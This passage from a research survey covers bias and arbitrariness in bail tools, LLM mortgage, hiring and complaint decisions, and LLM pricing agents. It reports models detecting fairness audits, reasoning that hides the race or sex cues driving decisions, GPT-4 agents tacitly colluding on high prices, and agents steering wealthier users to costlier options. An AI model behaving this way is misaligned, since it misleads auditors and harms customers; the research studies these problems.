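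The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. The exact share is uncertain, but luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in their version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and treated the facts in the score similarly, but they differed in how they used information the tool left out. Judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, based on a written report that included details such as the defendant's address and any warnings from court staff.

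The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts barely predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors that did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

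One test examined how judges reacted after hearing the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gave judges almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The effect was larger for non-white defendants.

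Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were stronger, although former police officers were less likely to be. A court or lender that wanted to give discretion only to people who use it well would therefore have to track their overrides and how the cases turned out.

The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool, so most judges' overrides did not make decisions more equal. Following a tool can also produce unequal decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* reports that a machine-learning model for New York City, trained without data on race, recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

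### Unequal use of a lenient recommendation

People can also make a recommendation's effects less equal by following it more often for some groups than for others. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. The state's tool was a checklist that gave points for yes-or-no answers, mostly about a defendant's criminal record, and converted the total into low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, about 90% of all defendants, without requiring money. A judge could override this by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

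Before the law took effect, judges set lenient bail in 31% of the cases it would cover. Recommending lenient bail raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, so judges still overrode the recommendation roughly half the time.

In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated the two groups similarly before the law took effect. Afterwards, among people with the same recommendation, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap across all defendants was 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the tool, it would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores.

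Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters, and what remained could have been chance. Judges with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all their defendants. A Black defendant was still less likely to benefit than a white defendant with an identical score, and a check for bias within each judge's decisions would have missed this disparity. The same can happen with car dealers who each charge a flat markup. Albright's figures concern bail terms, not later misconduct, so they don't show which judges made better predictions. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison and concentrates on why recommendations work at all.

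A recommendation can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. Judges already knew that people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors were low risk, but the recommendation still raised the share of these defendants given lenient bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame, since they could point to the state's advice if someone they released committed a crime.

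Fear of blame can also make people follow harsh advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A loan officer who is blamed for every default, but never for turning away a good applicant, has a similar reason to accept an algorithm's refusals and override its approvals.

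### Evidence from newer systems

Apart from Credit2B's neural network, the tools in these studies were a colour-coded test, a points score and a checklist. These tools leave out a lot, which should give people plenty of room to improve on them, but a better model leaves less room. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's score with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Credit2B's model already did as well as its users on companies with social media accounts.

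Recent studies of lending suggest that the value of an override still depends on what the person knows and wants. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the paper's presentation slides, people made all the company's decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, as the commission-paid underwriters' interests did in Jansen and colleagues' experiment.

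How an employer tells people to use the advice also matters. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. These officers apparently had useful knowledge they would otherwise have set aside. The experiment compared two ways of using AI advice, so it supports asking reviewers for their own judgement but doesn't establish that they would do better than the AI deciding alone. The same encouragement could do harm where reviewers resemble the weaker bail judges, who already overrode their tool as often as the stronger ones did.

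## Language models deciding applications and complaints

People can improve on a scoring model when they know things it can't take in, such as a supplier's notes about a customer who promised to pay. A language model can read those notes, so a company could give it the whole file and ask for a decision. But that would bring back much of the discretion that scoring models removed.

A scoring model applies one formula to a fixed list of inputs. The formula may be complicated, but the same inputs give the same score, and the lender can check how changing one input affects it. A language model predicts text from everything in its prompt, including the applicant's phrasing and the order of the options as well as the facts. Nobody has set how much a late payment should weigh relative to a steady job, and the balance can shift with the surrounding words.

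Instructions often leave the decision open too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models settle complaints against banks. The models were told that compensation "may be warranted" if a bank's error had caused a loss, so they had to decide when it was.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero removes this randomness in principle, but small differences in how computers group requests and round numbers can still change the answer. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent one model the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

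Lenders do not normally let language models approve mortgages. Established models usually predict better than language models from tables of numbers, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. But lenders could use language models to extract facts from free text, and any bias could then carry over into the credit decision. Companies already use language models to sort complaints and screen job applicants.

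### Mortgage files that differ only in race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025), the language model study that Public Citizen summarised, used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The researchers made six versions of each, with a Black or White applicant and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They prompted language models with facts such as income, debts and race, and asked whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

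OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants with identical files, and it recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher for them. A White applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce approvals that much, or by about 30 points to raise the interest rate that much. The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. At a score of 654, the estimated difference in interest rates was 47 basis points, or about $35,700 in extra interest over thirty years on an average loan of $334,000.

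Bowen and colleagues gave the same files to seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that were available in April 2024. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The share of applications they recommended approving ranged from 58% with one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99% or 100% with Meta's Llama 3 models, so a lender that switched models could unintentionally change its credit standard. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the prompts that described the borrower as Black, but answered nearly all the others. When it did answer, it recommended approval for Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often.

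A lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced race with names commonly associated with Black or White Americans, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in rates. Naming the city with the largest Black share of residents in a state, instead of the one with the smallest, raised rates by 6 basis points. Names and cities can also suggest wealth, so race may not explain all of these gaps.

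Another test used 1,000 loans with real credit scores and repayment records. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's rates did not differ detectably between Black and White borrowers with similar credit. When the prompt included race, the gap was 43 basis points, according to conference slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), although the two groups had fallen behind on payments about equally often. Leaving race out therefore worked well for these short files, which contained few other clues to a borrower's race.

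Bowen and colleagues tested a remedy that kept race in the prompt but added "You should use no bias in making this decision". This eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to obey fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found racial gaps in several open models and warned that such instructions may hide bias instead of removing it.

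### Instructions that fail in a more realistic prompt

In hiring, instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt was more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in cues to race or sex, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

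The effect was hard to predict. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when the prompt also required a top-10% candidate. Removing the praise of diversity from Meta's description of itself made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so a manager who checked only the explanations would not have noticed the bias.

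These gaps ran in the opposite direction to those in the mortgage study, so a company can't assume it knows which group a model will favour. The hiring results also cast doubt on the mortgage study's remedy, an instruction that Bowen and colleagues tested on a dozen lines of facts. A real file with letters, notes and company policy might undo its effect.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that represents race. If b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edit replaces v with

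v − (v·u − b)u.

If one group averages 2 along the direction and the other 6, the edit sets every résumé to 4. The edit reduced the gaps in open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, and companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have that access.

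### Equal approvals from a model that still represents race

Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, so an ordinary paired audit would find no bias.

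Inside the model, however, the difference between the paired files grew through most of the layers, then nearly disappeared in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann could turn almost all of a sample of approvals for White names into refusals by adding an enlarged copy of that difference partway through the calculation. They enlarged it to many times its natural size, so the experiment shows that the information can affect decisions, not that it normally does. But they also found that a small amount of extra training could create a racial gap, as could certain prompts that did not ask for one. A lender that passes an audit and then edits its prompt or retrains its model therefore needs another audit.

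### The difference between group bias and arbitrariness

The 22 pairs of mortgage files that received different decisions hardly affected the averages, but each difference would matter to the applicant. Decisions are arbitrary when they differ on the same facts because of something that should not matter, such as wording.

Suppose 100 people each write a complaint in both a plain style and a formal one. In five cases only the plain version wins money, and in five others only the formal version does. The result depends on wording in ten cases, but there is no group bias because both styles do equally well on average. If only the formal version won in all ten cases, there would also be a 10-percentage-point gap between the styles. An audit that compares only group averages would miss the effect of wording in the first example.

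Priest measured both problems with consumer complaints sent to the CFPB. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, two levels of education, three socioeconomic levels and three kinds of place, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then chose a remedy for its own rewrites: no action, a correction without payment, or money. Jev, a TypeSafe model that gives a probability for each option, judged both sets of rewrites. The main test used 1,000 new complaints, which produced 72,000 rewrites, and Priest registered its hypotheses in advance.

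Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated and better-off people did slightly better. The largest gap in money decisions was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. Individual decisions varied much more.

| Model | Versions that won money | Chance that two versions of a complaint got different money decisions | Complaints on which the 36 versions were not unanimous |
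|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, set to match | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The chance of a different decision looks small partly because most complaints won no money in any style. Based on the figures for GPT-4o-mini, both versions would win money in 67 of 1,000 pairs, and only one would in another 38. So in more than a third of the pairs where at least one version won money, the other won none.

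The content of the complaints did affect the models' decisions. Priest also had GPT-4o-mini edit some complaints to add a documented bank error or to make the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference in outcome between these two edits was at least 49 times as large as any gap between groups of styles.

Another possible explanation is that the rewrites accidentally changed some facts. Two other models checked a sample. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, though they often disagreed about which ones. Excluding the flagged rewrites reduced the chance that GPT-4o-mini made a different money decision only from 5.0% to 4.7% in that sample. Errors that neither checker noticed could explain some of the remaining differences, but probably not most of them.

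Differences between groups explained very little of the variation. For Jev, the probability of money varied between versions of a complaint, and an estimated 1.6% of that variation came from effects of the writer's supposed background that appeared in both sets of rewrites. Another 47% depended on which model had done the rewriting, and much of the rest came from the wording of individual rewrites.

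The styles were language models' imitations of how groups write, and they did not cover dialect, race, sex or second-language writers. The gaps between real groups could therefore be larger or smaller. Priest also did not give the same complaints to human staff, so it isn't clear that people would have been more consistent. Human decisions can be arbitrary too. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker bail judges released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case of violent crime.

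### Putting every complaint into one style

If writing style causes unequal treatment, a company could have a model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before deciding it. Priest tried this on 500 complaints. On a scale that counts all three remedies, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its social and economic gap by 87%. In money decisions alone, the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points and the social and economic gap from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

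With Jev, the same rewriting turned a small advantage for older and college-educated styles into a small disadvantage. A company would therefore have to test the rewriting together with the model that makes the decision.

Neither model's individual decisions became clearly steadier. Rewriting a complaint in a standard style still produces one of many possible wordings, and the decision can depend on which one. Priest also tried taking a majority vote across three standard styles. The chance of a different money decision from GPT-4o-mini fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be luck, and the process cost three times as much as using one style.

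The standard versions were also less emotional, so they could hide signs that a customer was in distress. Priest recommends using these versions only for the automated decision and keeping the originals for the record and any human reviewer.

### When noise looks like bias

Random variation between answers can also make a model seem biased when it isn't. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft and then worked out how to correct it.

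Their benchmark, AgentFairBench, contains invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appears under six kinds of name, for Black, Hispanic and White men and women. The early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two answers to the same prompt. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which looked like evidence of discrimination.

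But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.13σ for two answers and 2.53σ for six. The ratio is 2.25, so nearly the whole result would have appeared even if the names had made no difference.

The corrected method compares the spread across the six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce in six answers. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise by sending identical prompts two or three times. They also shuffled the six group labels within each profile thousands of times to see how often chance would separate the groups' average scores as much as the real labels did. This second test can detect a small difference that recurs across profiles, even when it can't be distinguished from noise in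 any single profile.

Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made 7,909 decisions. Of 34 combinations of model, subject and type of prompt, four showed a group difference in the shuffling test after a correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and names typical of White men scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Each group had five names, so the effect might come from particular names rather than from race or sex.

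No lending or triage combination passed this test, but only Haiku and Llama had complete results for lending and triage, on 12 profiles per subject. With three repeats, the test would detect a large effect (0.8 standard deviations of the noise) about nine times in ten but miss a moderate one (0.5) about half the time. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loan applications and 36% of those meant to be clear refusals, which left less room for a name to change its decision. Llama was better at separating strong applications from weak ones, and still showed no consistent group difference in lending.

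The benchmark's title refers to agents, but each decision came from a single model call. One type of prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked the model to play both an advocate and a sceptic. A third let the model request more information, but it never received any. The group differences did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate. This is weak evidence about an agent that searches records, questions an applicant and acts on the answers, because an early mistake could affect every later step.

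### Which models have been tested

More recent models have done well on the same profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and triage showed a difference after correction. When the models ranked candidates, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference, or larger. In lending, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out gaps as large as those in an earlier study of charity requests.

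These models can also identify an obvious audit. When given four identical applications with different names, they ranked them all equal and usually described the request afterwards as a test of fairness or bias. They may have done so because they detected a test, or simply because equal ranks are correct for identical files, so the result is uninformative. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore put the names on applications of varying quality, where the models seldom mentioned a test unless prompted, and still found no racial gap.

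Medical evidence is similar. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model set-ups on 50 cases written by clinicians and found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after study-wide correction for multiple testing. But the models did not all behave alike, so the study recommends a separate audit of each set-up in use. A lender would need to do the same, because the prompt and the choice of model both affect the decision.

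As of December 2026, none of these hiring, lending and complaint studies has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. AgentFairBench included an earlier Fable model, but has complete results for it only in hiring. Priest used no Google or Anthropic model to decide complaints. The newest models with published lending results in these studies are the five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. None of the studies measured how often rewording a loan application changes the decision.

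## AI agents that quote and negotiate prices

A language model that judges a loan application gives one answer about a completed file, while a pricing agent makes an offer, reads the reply and decides what to offer next. Car dealers charged Black customers more in this kind of negotiation. Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

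### What a pricing agent works with

The company that deploys an agent decides what information it gets, what it may offer and what it should maximise. A car dealer might give its agent the cost of the car and the customer's messages, let it quote any price between a minimum and the sticker price, and tell it to maximise profit. If a customer's wording or neighbourhood helps predict how much she will pay, the agent can use that information to raise the dealer's profit, much as a lender can with demand-based pricing.

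Bargaining can also lead to unequal prices even when every customer gets the same offers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers started far above cost and lowered their prices slowly over several rounds. Suppose an agent opens at $30,000 and lowers its price by $500 each round. A buyer who accepts in the second round pays $29,500, and one who waits until the fifth pays $28,000. If one group of customers tends to accept sooner, it will pay more on average.

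Some models have been poor at negotiating prices. In *PrefBench* (2026), language models sold customised vehicles to simulated buyers after reading a short description of each one. They closed more than 99% of deals, but even the best model made only slightly more profit than a seller that acted at random.

### A formula and a language model that buy freight

In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) compared offers chosen by a language model with offers set by a formula. Two of the three researchers work for a freight brokerage. A freight broker hires a trucking company, or carrier, for each load and tries to pay as little as possible. In the study, pricing software gave the broker a minimum rate, a maximum rate and a target halfway between them. The broker and carrier had ten rounds to agree, and the software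 changed the target partway through.

The formula sets the offer in round t at

minimum + (t/10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum),

where β is 3 divided by the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. The broker therefore gives way quickly when it has little to gain from holding out, and slowly when it has more. If the minimum is $2,000 and the target is $2,020, β is 3 and the offer in round 5 is already 79% of the way to the target. If the target is $2,150, β is 0.4 and the offer is only 18% of the way there.

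A change in the target could make this formula produce a lower offer than the last one. Suppose the target is $2,060, so the offer in round 5 is $2,030. If the target then falls to $2,040, the formula gives only $2,028 for round 6. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by finding the first step on the new curve that is at least as high as the last offer. Here that is step 7, so the broker offers $2,032 and continues from there. No new offer goes above the current target. If the last offer was higher than the new target, the broker repeats it.

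Templates or a language model then only put the price into words, so a carrier can't get a higher rate by persuading the model. The unconstrained model was GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. Its prompt included the three rates, the round number and an instruction to get the lowest rate it could while still reaching a deal. There were 2,250 negotiations with the model and 225 with the formula, all over invented loads with five types of scripted carrier.

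| Type of carrier | Deals reached by the language model | Deals reached by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way steadily | 97.6% | 100% |
| Gives way only near the deadline | 97.1% | 100% |
| Copies the broker's concessions | about 60% | 93.3% |
| Opens very high, then moves little | 60.9% | 24.4% |
| Hardly moves at all | 32.9% | 4.4% |
| All carriers | 69.6% | 64.4% |

The 60% follows from the overall rate, since the model negotiated equally often with each type. The overall difference between the model and the formula could be due to chance. Being free to pay up to the maximum probably helped the model a lot with the two most stubborn types. The most stubborn carrier walked away in round 8 unless the broker had moved 60% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, but the formula stopped at the target, which was halfway unless the software had raised it.

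On completed deals, the formula saved 69.0% of the range between the minimum and maximum rates, and the model saved 64.2%. But this comparison leaves out failed negotiations, and deals with stubborn carriers cost more. Applying the formula's savings with each type of carrier to the model's mix of deals gives an average of about 63%. The formula's advantage therefore seems to come from closing fewer expensive deals rather than getting better prices, though it made too few deals with the most stubborn carriers for a precise comparison. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, both brokers saved just under 45% of the range.

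The clearest difference was that the model withdrew an offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average, while the formula never did. Nguyen and colleagues say carriers take a withdrawn offer as a sign of bad faith. The researchers advised the model in its prompt to start low and work upward, but deliberately did not forbid it to withdraw offers, so the study doesn't show that a model would break such a rule. In a separate test, simpler formulas also withdrew offers when the target changed, between 0.07 and 0.26 times per negotiation.

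The formula's offers depend on the load and the round, not on the carrier's name or way of writing, so two carriers negotiating over the same load under the same conditions would get the same offers. This rules out one kind of unequal treatment during bargaining, but the software that sets the minimum and the target could still treat groups differently.

### Contracts that lose money

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer. The product cost the seller 30 a unit and the buyer could resell it for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and they did so in 98.9% of the negotiations.

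Both sides had instructions in their prompts to reject any contract that would lose them money. The weakest models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. For example, a buyer might pay 2,600 for 40 units that can bring in at most 2,400. A simple program could calculate the profit and block the contract, whereas an instruction works only if the model does the calculation correctly.

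The choice of model also affected how the buyer and seller split the profit. When two copies of a model bargained with each other, the buyer received an average of 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The cost of delay that the prompt set for each side mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. A company could therefore change the prices its customers pay by switching models or editing a sentence in the prompt, without changing its pricing policy. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the latest, so the shares may have changed.

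### A separate price for every customer

An agent that deals with the same customers repeatedly can learn what each will pay. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market called Bazaar, where a language model competes with three simple pricing programs for 24 customers. In every round, the model offers each customer a version of the product at a price set for that customer. It receives its costs, a customer number and its notes on that customer. After each sale, the market reveals which offer won and at what price, but not the most the customer would have paid. The model may not sell below cost, and its goal is to maximise total profit.

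Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won 67.8% of the auctions and earned $2,976, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% and earned $2,614. The best of the 11 models earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made, so better models could charge customers much more.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that this differs from ordinary price discrimination because customers get different products and the model has no personal details about them. The argument is only partly convincing, because the model also chooses how much profit to take from each customer. They acknowledge that customers with similar preferences may belong to the same protected group, and recommend that companies check for unequal prices.

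### Sellers that keep prices high together

A limit on each agent can fail to prevent a harm that several agents cause together. If competing sellers all keep their prices high, customers gain little from comparing offers, even if every seller treats all its customers alike.

Fish and colleagues tested this with two agents that sold competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent received its costs, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds. It could also leave notes for itself, but could communicate with the other agent only through prices. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

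In this market, a product that costs $1 to make would sell for about $1.47 under normal competition and $1.92 if one company owned both sellers. At $1.92, each seller makes about $34 a round. If one cuts its price to $1.66, it makes about $41 a round while the other stays at $1.92. But if the other responds and both prices fall to $1.47, each makes only about $22. A seller that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high.

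The agents, which used GPT-4, quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and in the second, they mentioned that a lower price usually leads to more units sold. Both prompts led to high prices, but prices were higher with the first, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. The result also held with GPT-5.2.

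The agents occasionally wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, in about 220 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The original instructions didn't mention price wars, so a regulator who read only those instructions would not have found this concern.

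The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used the adoption rate across each station's brand.

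In a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adopting the software raised profit margins by about 15%. In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it, but did not rise if only some did. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted it. Stations without local competitors saw no increase. They should have gained too if the software had simply helped stations set better prices, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company broke competition law. The software was not based on language models.

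Newer experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers, or when sellers differ in time horizon or access to pricing data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% if one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less access to its rival's past prices. Three similar sellers raised prices by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Mixing larger and smaller models made little difference, so a market is not necessarily competitive just because companies use different models.

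Prices also depend on what information the agents receive. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. When agents received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only every 25 rounds or so, prices fell towards the competitive level. But when the two kinds of agent competed, prices could stay high. A company that keeps rivals' prices out of its agent's inputs may therefore help competition, but can't guarantee it alone.

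### What a buyer's agent can hide

Buyers can use agents too, and an agent might hide facts that a seller would use to discriminate. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller learns neither the buyer's name nor her address, so it can't charge her more because of her race or neighbourhood.

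Mukherjee and Chang point out that the same secrecy would make discrimination hard to prove. Claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact both require comparing groups of customers, which is impossible if the seller's records contain only anonymous agents. Retailers may also refuse to deal with agents, because they profit from knowing their customers. Anonymity is less useful for loans, since a lender needs to know who the borrower is and whether she has repaid earlier debts.

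An agent can also reveal a buyer's circumstances through the way it shops. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model buy headphones for invented customers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. Some versions of the agent received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. Others received only a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. A second model then read the conversations with the seller and estimated the most each customer would pay.

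When the agent had a description of the customer, the estimates of what the customer would pay followed the true amounts almost exactly. For two customers willing to pay $100 and $500, the estimates differed by about $400 on average. When the agent had only a secret budget, they differed by about $84. Removing every mention of the customer's job, possessions and lifestyle from the conversations did little to hide what the customer would pay, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed what kind of customer it represented. The experiment shows that a seller could work out what a buyer would pay, but the seller did not use the estimates to set prices. It also suggests that a buyer reveals less by telling her agent a budget than by describing her life.

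### Agents that cost their owners money

A buyer's own agent may also steer her towards expensive options. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented users' emails or profiles and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The requests and the available options were the same for every user. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gaps: the flights it recommended to wealthier users cost $198 more, and the insurance cost $284 a month more.

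A higher price is not always bad for the user, since a more expensive flight may be more comfortable. But some models took wealth into account even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Blocking the agent's access to financial information removed most of the gap. Blocking other facts, such as the user's job, did not, and sometimes widened the gap.

Buyers with weaker agents may pay more as well. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings. The more capable agents bought for less and sold for more. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, the buyer's share of the profit fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when the buyer used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 against the same seller. This loss was small, and differences between vendors were often larger. An agent's instructions can also affect the price. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh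 and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyers' agents, and the happy agents reached the most deals but paid more than the fearful ones. Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get good agents first, which would leave the people most exposed to discrimination with the least protection.

### Little direct evidence on race or sex

There is very little direct evidence on whether pricing agents quote different prices to people of different races or sexes. The freight and supply-chain studies did not test this, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out customers' identities, and Priyanshu and colleagues gave every user the same name, Alex.

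The closest studies tested advice from language models. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked models questions such as how much to offer for a car or pay a new employee, and changed only the other person's name. When the prompt gave few details, the average suggested salary for a security guard was $28,967 with names typical of Black people and $29,538 with names typical of White people. When the prompt included a starting figure, the gap shrank from $571 to $59, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A pricing agent with a reference price might therefore vary less by name than one without, but those models are now old and did not bargain. The more recent *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), with 80,000 queries in its second experiment, also tested advice, on how men and women should negotiate their pay.

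In the mortgage study by Bowen and colleagues, which did cover pricing, GPT-4 Turbo recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. But the model gave a single answer and had no instruction to maximise profit. A pricing agent has more opportunities to treat people differently, because it also decides how quickly to lower its price and when to stop bargaining.

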